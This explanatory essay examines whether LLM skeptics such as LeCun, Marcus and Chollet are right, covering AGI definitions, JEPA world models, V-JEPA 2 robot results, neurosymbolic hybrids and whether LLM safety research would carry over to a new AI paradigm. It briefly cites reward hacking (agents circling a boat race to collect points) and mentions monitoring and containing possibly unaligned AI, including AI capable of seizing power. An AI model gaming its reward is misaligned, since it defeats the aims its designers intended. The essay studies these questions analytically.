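# Language model skepticism, AI timelines and alignment work for a new AI paradigm

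## What the skeptics' view says, and the decision that depends on it

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text and that further training then turns into assistants, programmers and problem solvers. ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and AI companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars behind them. A few well-known researchers think the money is going into the wrong design. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of research efforts at his own company, AMI Labs, sees LLMs as essentially a dead end. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks will not get there alone. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs a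 series of reasoning tests for AI, has complained that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" through the enthusiasm for LLMs that it started. (The remark is an old one, which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, brought back into circulation.)

Many people who hear this conclude that advanced AI is a long way off and that research on making today's systems safe will be useless when it comes. Anyone who does or funds safety research has reason to ask whether that follows.

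### How companies make a language model

Developers start building a language model by collecting a great deal of text from the internet and digitized books. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to a network whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point in the text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability was 0.1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict the next token.

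Developers call this stage pretraining. It yields a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers have people rate its answers and train it further to make the preferred sort more likely. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a reward. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how developers give the model tasks with clear correct answers, such as programming problems and mathematical proofs, check its attempts automatically, and reward the ones that pass. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use comes from reinforcement learning, though most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining. After that the weights stay fixed, even if the model spends all day on a user's problem.

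The last ingredient is ordinary software, which the industry calls a harness. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert in a closed room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The harness is the program outside, which reads each slip, carries out the request and decides what information to send back. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The harness had more than 500,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the model outputs another.

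"Scaling up language models" now covers much more than training a bigger network on more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the gains increasingly come from work developers do after the initial training, including methods that let a model use more computing power on each answer. An argument that text prediction alone will never produce general intelligence could therefore be sound and still not apply to the systems that companies are selling.

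### AGI, transformative AI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. This definition is loose, and authors set different thresholds for meeting it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, sets the threshold at the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, each worth ten points, and measures them with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, which is about what one would expect of a system whose weights stay fixed.

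Those scores are out of date. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, the latest frontier model by late 2026 was GPT-6.2 Astra. The scoring rule is still useful, though, because it shows that a system with a zero in one area can't count as AGI under this definition, which requires the full score of 100, however well it does in the others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise observes that strong claims that AGI has arrived fail under this definition because it requires parity across the whole profile.

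People who judge AI by different standards can easily misunderstand each other. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, made together with Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that AI still cannot drive a car everywhere without help, which most 17-year-olds learn to do with 20 hours of practice. Both men could be right about the facts they cite.

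Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. This definition depends on consequences, so a system can meet it without being AGI, and an AGI can fail to meet it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system with no long-term memory might still do enough programming and science to change the world. An AGI might change very little for years if it cost too much to run.

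Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its designers or users intend. This is hard because training rewards whatever the designers managed to measure. In an early OpenAI experiment recounted in Transformer, AI agents steered boats in a racing game. The designers wanted them to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way, so the agents drove in circles collecting points.

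Some alignment researchers train models to be honest, some test them for dangerous behaviour, and others try to work out what a network computes inside, which is called interpretability. A few do mathematics. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* describes the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, a nonprofit with eight employees that is looking for a formula to predict what an AI system will do. "Safety research" is a wider term that also includes monitoring and containing systems that may not be aligned.

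### Four claims in one argument

The blogger Scott Alexander sums up the popular argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*: LLMs can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm, so it is too far away to worry about. A paradigm here is the basic design and training method of an AI system, as opposed to improvements within it. For someone choosing research there is usually one more step, about the value of the work itself. That makes four claims:

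- **The dead-end claim:** LLMs, however much developers scale and extend them, will not become AGI.
- **The new-paradigm claim:** AGI needs a different basic design or training method.
- **The long-wait claim:** AGI is therefore far off.
- **The obsolescence claim:** safety work on today's LLMs will not apply to it.

People tend to accept or reject these as a bundle, but a person can stop at any point in the list.

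Someone can accept the dead-end claim without accepting that AGI will come from a new paradigm. Perhaps nobody will ever build AGI, or perhaps the LLM will be one part of a larger system whose other parts arrive as additions to existing products, with no break that anyone would call a new paradigm. Marcus gives the second possibility some support. Infobae reports that he told an interviewer that companies have been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023. He calls the result neurosymbolic AI, meaning a combination of neural networks with explicit rules or programs, which is roughly what he had been recommending. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds a somewhat similar view. He thinks existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation" and, according to Transformer, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. If the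 worry is transformative AI, the new-paradigm claim may be irrelevant, since an LLM that never qualifies as AGI could still transform the economy or do great damage.

Even if AGI needs a new paradigm, that does not settle how long it will take. Alexander grants the need for the sake of argument but disputes that AGI must therefore be far off, because earlier paradigms came along often enough that the next could be only a few years away. LLMs might also fall short of AGI but become good enough researchers to invent their own successor. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, interviewed by Transformer, considers this possible but does not expect it soon, while others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two. Investors have already given more than $1 billion each to AMI Labs and to Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to build AI from reinforcement learning without human data,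 but this funding does not show whether either company's approach will work.

The skeptics disagree about how worrying AI is. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. In *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (PBS News, 2026), Marcus argued that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Someone who doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI can evidently hold either attitude.

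LeCun offers one reason to believe the obsolescence claim. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he says the systems he wants would be controllable and safe "by design", whereas LLMs depend on fine-tuning for their safety. If he is right, much of what researchers now know about fine-tuning would no longer be useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who gives another reason, though he doesn't discuss new paradigms as such. He thinks alignment research resembles aviation safety, where engineers patch one small problem after another and learn nothing deep without contact with the actual machine. Patches for one machine may well not fit the next. But aviation safety also includes methods for investigating crashes, which remained useful when jets replaced propellers.

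The Alignment Forum post *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first…* assumes that the first AI capable of seizing power will not be an LLM, and still finds two ways for present work to help. Some of the work carries over directly, since a test that looks only at a system's behaviour can be run on any system. The rest helps indirectly, because trustworthy LLMs could help train and monitor their successor. The post concedes that research on the reasoning text of LLMs would transfer poorly. It also concedes that a different design might generalize differently from its training, in which case a test that predicts an LLM's behaviour would not predict the new system's. None of this depends much on dates, because methods go out of use when the design changes, and a design can change a lot in two years or hardly at all in twenty.

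Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder gives the dead-end claim a probability of 80%. If it is true, she gives the new-paradigm claim 90%; if both are true, she gives the long wait 50%; and if all three hold, she gives obsolescence 50%. The probability that all four claims are true is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18. Although the skeptics have largely convinced her about LLMs, she should put less than one chance in five on the conclusion that people usually draw from them. With the same numbers, the probability of a new paradigm arriving without a long wait is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. That outcome is twice as likely and calls for nearly the opposite behaviour.

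### How new is a new paradigm?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests thinking of a new paradigm as a branch of a family tree rather than a clean break. In this tree, today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor with each other and a more distant one with everything else that descends from early neural networks. The dates and advances in the table are his.

| Advance | What it added | What a design that branches off here would share with today's LLMs |
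|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (1950s) | Simple units whose connections change with experience | Learning by adjusting connections, and little else |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | Several layers of such units | Layered networks |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | Many layers, much data, much computing power | Large, opaque networks that learn from data |
| Transformer and LLM (2017) | A network design that relates each token to the others around it, and text prediction on a large scale | The architecture, and probably a great deal of knowledge from human writing |
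| Chat tuning (2022) | Training on human ratings | The habits of an assistant that takes instructions in words |
| Reasoning (2024) | A chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, and more computing power per answer | Nearly everything, including reasoning that people can read |

The later a new system branches off from the path to LLMs, the more it has in common with them, and the more likely it is that tools developed on LLMs will work on it. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. The brain shows that a neural network can be generally intelligent, but not that only neural networks can be. Some people do build systems without them. Case and Danger describe one such system, a puzzle solver, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, though they call it a proof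 of concept and do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

LeCun's proposal branches off after deep learning and before the LLM. He would keep large trained networks but have them learn to predict how the world changes instead of predicting words. Marcus would combine deep learning with explicit symbols and rules, which come from a tradition outside this tree. Chollet, whom Alexander does not place on the tree, favours program synthesis, a search for short programs that reproduce given examples. He would use neural networks mainly to guide the search.

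Two of those three are hybrids that contain an LLM, and hybrids are hard to classify by descent. They may share almost everything with today's systems or almost nothing, depending on how much of their ability comes from the LLM. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first…* instead ranks alternatives by their similarity to LLMs. The most similar is an LLM that gains most of its abilities by updating a store of memories while its weights stay fixed. Neurosymbolic hybrids come next, followed by AIs that learn to pursue goals before they have a full picture of the world. Many people would call the first of these an ordinary product update, so a forecaster who predicts "a new paradigm" tells us little without specifying how similar it would be to LLMs.

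### The decision

A researcher with five working years to spend, or a foundation that can pay ten salaries, must choose how to divide effort between LLMs and preparing for some other design, because the skeptics may be right. An online essay, *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, offers a useful framework for this choice. The first superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) either is an LLM or is not, so the two probabilities add up to 100%, and a person's effort changes the chances of a good outcome in one case, the other, or both. The essay also recommends work that makes LLMs more capable, but one can use the framework without accepting that recommendation.

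Filling in the books takes seven judgements. They come in this order because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For instance, someone who becomes nearly certain that LLMs will reach AGI has little reason to study the alternatives.

1. What do LeCun, Marcus and Chollet each think is missing, and what would they build? Nobody can prepare for "something else"; it has to be a particular design.
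2. How does the dead-end claim stand against results up to late 2026? The answer sets the weight that a non-LLM future deserves.
3. Does the need for a new paradigm mean a long wait? If it does, there is time to train people and lay foundations first.
4. How would such an AI arrive, and how much warning would researchers and regulators get? Waiting to see the new design is a sensible plan only if months or years separate its first results from its dangerous ones.
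5. Which present safety methods depend on features peculiar to LLMs, and which carry over to other designs?
6. What new safety work would the proposed designs need, and how much of it can anyone do before the systems exist?
7. Given all this, how much effort should go to LLMs, how much to a possible successor, and how much to work that would be useful for either?

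## What LeCun says is missing, and the system he would build

LeCun's main complaint about LLMs is that they cannot predict what their actions will do. In the lecture that Brown University reported, he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with a good world model can compare actions before taking any of them. LeCun thinks almost none of today's AI agents can do this. He has offered several reasons why text prediction won't give them this ability. The reasons are independent, so each needs its own test.

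### Compounding errors

An LLM writes one token, adds it to the text, and writes the next. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a talk at MIT, argued that this procedure dooms it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If there is no way back, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

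If e is 0.001, or one bad token in a thousand, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, and they usually aren't. One misunderstanding tends to produce a run of wrong tokens. If errors come in clusters of ten, the same average rate of one per thousand leaves about 90% of 1,000-token answers with no errors.

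The formula also assumes that a mistake is permanent. In practice, a model can write a wrong line, run the program, read the error message and correct the line. Suppose that after a mistake each further token has a 5% chance of bringing the answer back on course. The probability of being off course then levels off at 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, as the answer gets longer. LeCun's formula is more accurate when nothing checks the work, or when the mistake is an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

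This makes the argument easy to test. If he is right, the share of correct answers should keep falling by the same factor with every thousand tokens, rather than leveling off as it should if models recover from their errors. Even without recovery, the formula sets no lower limit on e, and cutting e from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct from 37% to 90%.

Some other criticisms on LeCun's 2023 slides are weaker now. He listed mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs are not good for. He also objected that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation per token, which matters less now that they can write a longer chain of thought for a harder problem.

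### What a child has seen

LeCun argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In rough numbers, a training set of 20 trillion tokens, at 3 bytes each, is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain 2 megabytes a second, she has received about 115 terabytes, nearly twice as much.

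That lead depends on the estimate of 2 megabytes a second, and halving that rate would put the text slightly ahead. The lead was larger when LLMs were trained on less text. In 2023 LeCun put an LLM's training data at 1 to 2 trillion tokens, or 3 to 6 terabytes, which would put the child ahead by a factor of about 20 to 40.

A bigger problem is that most of what a child sees repeats what she saw a moment earlier. If she stares at a wall for a minute, she takes in 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing, whereas people write text to tell each other things. If compression could shrink her visual stream a hundredfold, she would be left with a little over 1 terabyte, and the text would contain 50 times as much data.

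LeCun's theory of learning offers an answer to this. His 2022 position paper describes self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data, as capturing how the parts of an input depend on each other. Without redundancy there would be no dependencies to capture. But if only some of the value of data survives repetition, comparing byte counts does little to support either side. People blind from birth also grow up intelligent without any of those terabytes of visual data.

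The better form of the argument is that much common sense never gets written down, because everyone who can read already has it. That could be true whatever the byte counts are, and researchers can check it by testing LLMs on physical situations that nobody has described.

### Words and pixels

An objection about uncertainty shaped LeCun's own design. An LLM can put a probability on every possible next token only because its dictionary has a limited number of entries, perhaps 100,000. A small video frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits, and no network can list a probability for each frame.

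Predicting a single frame fails when more than one future is possible. If a car is coming to a fork in the road and may go left or right, the single picture with the smallest average error is a blur with a faint car on each branch. Early video predictors did produce blurry pictures.

Developers have found ways around this, and programs can now generate sharp video, so the claim that machines can't predict continuous data in detail is too strong. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, makes the narrower point that predicting in such detail is wasteful. Nobody can predict the ripples on a pond or how the leaves of a tree will move in the wind, and a robot crossing the garden doesn't need to. He wants a system that learns which details to ignore.

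### The 2022 design

The same paper describes the whole system. LeCun says that almost all of its ideas come from other people and that he mostly combined them. All the modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in one module's output would change the final cost, and can use gradient descent both to learn and to plan.

- **Perception** turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a representation of the current state of the world, in the form of a long list of numbers.
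- **The world model** fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the states that would follow from imagined actions. An extra input, called a latent variable, stands for what it can't know, such as which way the car will turn. Changing that input gives a different future.
- **The cost module** gives each state a single number, which is lower for better states. Part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers, and no training can alter it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives not wasting energy as an example.
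- **The critic** is the trainable part of the cost module. It estimates the intrinsic costs that a state will lead to later.
- **Short-term memory** stores states together with their costs. The critic learns from these records by taking an old state and adjusting itself to predict the cost that followed.
- **The actor** proposes sequences of actions and searches for the cheapest. For familiar tasks it also has a fast mode, which goes straight from state to action without any prediction. Training can copy the results of slow planning into the fast mode, much as a learner driver stops having to think about the clutch.
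- **The configurator** prepares the other modules for the task at hand, sets subgoals and adjusts how heavily each cost counts.

LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. This is a serious gap, because working out what to do first to reach a distant goal is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

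### One planning cycle

In this example, a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee to a table in three moves. The steps below follow LeCun's order, but the cost values are invented.

1. The perception module encodes the camera image as the current state.
2. The actor proposes three fast moves.
3. The world model predicts the state after each move. In the last of them, the coffee has spilled.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states. A fast move costs 1 in energy and a spill costs 10, so the total is 1 + 1 + 11 = 13.
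5. The actor looks for something cheaper, and the world model and cost module evaluate each new candidate. Three slow moves cost 2 each, or 6 in total. Slowing down only for the corner also avoids the spill, at 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
6. The robot carries out the first move of the cheapest plan. Then the camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.
7. The memory stores the state and its cost, for training the critic.

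In a longer task, the critic would estimate the costs beyond the third move. If the cup were empty, the configurator could set the weight on spills to zero, and the planner would choose three fast moves, for a total cost of 3. It would also choose them if the cup were full but the world model failed to predict the spill, which is one reason to ask whether such a planner would be safe.

Engineers have long used this procedure, called model predictive control, to run industrial plants. They usually write the model and the cost function by hand, but LeCun wants the machine to learn the model and part of the cost.

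Planning in small movements works for a cup of coffee but not for a trip abroad. LeCun's slides use the example of getting from his office at New York University to Paris. A high-level model would predict only that he will be at the airport and then in Paris. Being at the airport becomes the goal for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi, and so on down to standing up from the chair. The 2022 paper calls this kind of planning largely unsolved.

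### How JEPA learns, and how it can collapse

LeCun's world model is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, called an encoder, turns an observation x, such as the first part of a video, into a representation s_x. Another encoder turns the continuation y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x, sometimes using a latent variable z. Training penalizes the distance between this estimate and s_y. Because the system doesn't reconstruct the video, its encoders can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves and ripples.

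But the encoders are also free to drop everything else. If both give the same output for every video, say a row of zeros, the predictor only has to output zeros too. Its error is then zero on all the training data, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. An LLM can't fail this way because the right answer is the next token in the training text, and the network can't change it.

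One remedy is to add mismatched pairs, such as the start of one video with the end of another, and train the system to give those a high error. LeCun dislikes such contrastive methods because the number of mismatched pairs they need can grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers to reward the encoders for keeping information. For example, a method called VICReg penalizes the encoder if any number in the representation hardly varies from one video to another, or if two numbers rise and fall together. The training must also limit the information in z, because otherwise z could carry the whole answer and the predictor would merely copy it.

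### V-JEPA 2

LeCun and his former colleagues at Meta ran the fullest public test of these ideas. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the system predict the representation of what was missing. To prevent collapse, they used a slowly updated copy of the encoder to compute the targets and trained only the original to match them, rather than using contrastive pairs or VICReg. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the approach as a shift from generating the future to predicting the parts of it that matter.

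The trained system was good at recognizing motion and better than earlier models at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. Its top five guesses included the correct action 39.7% of the time (averaged over the types of action), compared with 27.6% for the best previous system. Its accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead.

For planning, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. They then ran the system on arms in two labs that had contributed no training data. A person supplied a picture of the goal. The planner sampled hundreds of possible movements, predicted the representation each would lead to, kept the movements whose predicted representations were closest to that of the goal picture, and sampled again around them. After ten rounds, the arm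 moved and the planner started over.

The table shows success rates averaged over the two labs, with ten trials of each task in each lab. Octo is a rival system that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
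| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These figures are rough because each task had only 20 trials. Sixteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%. The lead over Octo is too large to be luck on most of the tasks, but it could be luck on moving the box. Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, perhaps because the longer task came with pictures of the stages in between.

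The team also compared their planner with one that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, so the comparison tests LeCun's argument about wasted detail. The Cosmos planner took 4 minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. The JEPA planner took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates, so it spent about 1/150 as much time on each. This supports LeCun's view that planning with generated video is inefficient. It is weaker evidence about which design models the world better, because Cosmos was a far larger network, had time to consider fewer candidates, and was run by a team with a rival product. The team also said that nobody had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot.

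The system lacked much of the 2022 design. It had no critic, and its cost measured only the distance to a target picture. People did the configurator's job by photographing each stage of the task, and a fixed timetable switched from one picture to the next. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

Assran and colleagues also note that errors accumulate when the system feeds its own predictions back in to look further ahead. LeCun raises the same objection to LLMs. The planner limits these errors by looking only a short way ahead, making one move and then checking the camera, much as a programming assistant limits its errors by running its code. If feedback from the world helps the planner, it should presumably help LLMs too.

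The system trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, yet a four-year-old can put a cup on a shelf without photographs of the steps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the clips were short and low-resolution and the system couldn't act while it watched. Still, it suggests that machines need a better way of learning from what they see more than they need extra hours of video.

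### Results in 2026, and AMI Labs

Later work has been mixed. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May offered a proof in support of JEPA's training target but showed that current models are brittle. On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted another study. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), it claims that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that only size matters. But small specialized models often beat large general ones at the tasks they were built for, so the result's importance depends heavily on how the study measures a picture of the world and whether it tests anything LLMs are built to do.

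AMI Labs is LeCun's attempt to turn the design into working systems. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Michael Rabbat, who helped lead the V-JEPA 2 work, runs the company's research on world models. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, the company says it wants to build AI that understands how the real world works, keeps long-term memories, reasons, plans and stays safely under control. It hopes to work with manufacturers, biomedical firms and robotics companies, but LeCun gave no date for a first model.

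AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned from the start that the company was beginning with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months. He also predicted that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding." AMI does not appear to have released a product by late 2026. In July its head of research and innovation, Pascale Fung, argued at a machine learning conference that JEPA has a built-in advantage over world models that generate video, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. Outsiders have had little chance to check this claim. AMI had promised to publish much of its code, but by September it had become a leading example of secrecy among world model companies, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story.

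## What Marcus and Chollet say is missing, and the systems they would build

LeCun would change what a neural network learns to predict, but he would still have it learn nearly everything. Gary Marcus and François Chollet doubt that a network is enough on its own. Marcus wants to combine it with explicit rules and records of facts, while Chollet wants a machine that writes a short program for each new problem.

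### A rule that stops at the edge of the training data

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, makes his case with an experiment he first published in 1998. A small neural network has to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, all even numbers, so they end in 0. The table shows how it typically handles numbers it hasn't seen.

| Input | A person's answer | The network's answer |
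|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

It copies the even numbers correctly and turns the odd ones into even ones. A person who sees the four training examples concludes that the output always equals the input, or f(x) = x. Here x is a variable, which can stand for any number, including 10101, which has more digits than any of the examples.

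The network learned something narrower because each digit has its own input and output, so learning to copy the other three digits did not help it copy the last one. Training changes the connections from an input in proportion to that input's value. The last input was always 0, so its connections never changed. The correct last output was also always 0, so training pushed that output toward 0.

The network's rule, "copy the first three digits and write 0", fits the four examples just as well as "copy everything". People prefer the second rule because they assume that all the columns work the same way. An engineer can build that assumption into a network by making the digits share one set of weights, and LLMs already do something similar, since a transformer applies the same weights to every token. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of network lacks a useful assumption, but not that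 every network must lack it.

A weaker version of the point still applies to any trained system. The rule it has learned may fail on some inputs, and nobody will have noticed if all the test cases resembled the training data. Marcus calls the result "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails in others that seem almost the same. One of his examples is an image classifier that recognizes school buses but not a school bus lying on its side on a snowy road.

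### Keeping track of particular facts

Marcus also thinks networks are bad at remembering which fact belongs to which thing. He gave GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, a story about someone who had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. When he asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 output "at my mom's house." In another test, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2's total was seventeen.

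Both answers are of the right kind, a place and a number. GPT-2 had learned what usually follows such sentences, but it had no dependable record of these particular clothes and frogs. Today's LLMs answer both questions easily, so the examples no longer prove much by themselves, but they still show that Marcus wants a system to keep a record that changes when the situation changes.

Ordinary software routinely keeps such records. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus explains how with school algebra. If x = y + 2 and y is 12, then x is 14. The program attaches the value 12 to the variable y, which programmers call binding, and then adds 2. This works equally well for values of y that nobody has tried. A database similarly stores each person's address under that person's name, so changing one address doesn't affect the others.

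### Marcus's hybrid

Marcus's proposal has four parts: an architecture that joins neural networks to symbol manipulation, a large store of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), methods of reasoning, and what he calls cognitive models. A cognitive model is an explicit description of the things in the current situation, their properties and their relations. He compares it to the record a video game keeps of where each character is and what it is carrying, which the game updates after every move.

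A hybrid might deal with the frogs like this:

1. A neural network reads "six frogs on a log" and turns it into a record: location, log; frogs, 6.
2. It reads "two leave, but three join" and turns that into two instructions: subtract 2, add 3.
3. Conventional code carries out the instructions and stores the result, 7.
4. A reasoning program combines the record with general knowledge to answer questions that the text never raised, such as whether the log would sink if each frog weighed a kilogram.

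The system includes a network because symbols alone do badly at the first two steps. Marcus concedes in the Nautilus essay that purely symbolic systems have done a poor job of recognizing images and speech. He uses spell-checking to show why one would want both approaches. Programmers once wrote rules about likely typing errors, such as swapped letters. Google could instead use millions of users' corrections of "teh book" to "the book", without any rules. But its search engine also corrects "cleopxjqco", which probably no user had typed before, to "Cleopatra", so past corrections can't fully explain how it works.

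Marcus's best evidence is a 2021 contest to write a program that plays NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so a player can't memorize the map. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one. Marcus suspects that it won because the game rewards reasoning about objects and their relations. A more mundane explanation is that the programmers knew NetHack well and wrote what they knew into the program, which wouldn't help with a brand-new game.

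Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued against building in knowledge in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power kept beating methods that relied on human expertise. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples were closed-ended tasks, such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. That reply was reasonable in 2020, but it is weaker now that LLMs, which owe most of their ability to data and computing power, can hold a conversation about almost anything.

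The hardest part of the proposal is giving the system knowledge. The computer scientist Doug Lenat spent much of his life writing down common sense in a form machines could use, and nobody wants to repeat that by hand. Marcus wants systems that acquire abstract knowledge for themselves, but joining an LLM to classical reasoning would not achieve this. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared such a hybrid to the fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people. He thought it worth exploring, but admitted it would not be enough to produce a system that can watch something and work out how it functions. By 2026 he was describing current AI agents as a first version of the hybrid, so presumably they lack this ability too.

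### Chollet's definition of intelligence

By Chollet's definition, the NetHack winner was not very intelligent, because its programmers had supplied the intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to judging a system by its skill at any single task. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, he says, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the skill then reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his formula is

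intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. If the training data contains the answer, the difficulty is zero, and success adds nothing to the score. Suppose two systems solve the same new puzzles equally well, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. The score is divided by the sum of knowledge and experience, which is 20 for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so the first is 50 times as intelligent by this measure.

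Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job. Nobody has a general method for finding that length, so a system's score can't be calculated directly. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a practical substitute. It gives every solver the same few examples and is meant to require only knowledge that people are born with or pick up very early, such as the idea of an object.

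Some critics think the definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that acquiring skills efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says ARC may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Chollet also has a test for AGI that doesn't depend on any one puzzle format. He said AGI will be here when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI (quoted in ARC Prize, 2025).

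### What an ARC puzzle asks

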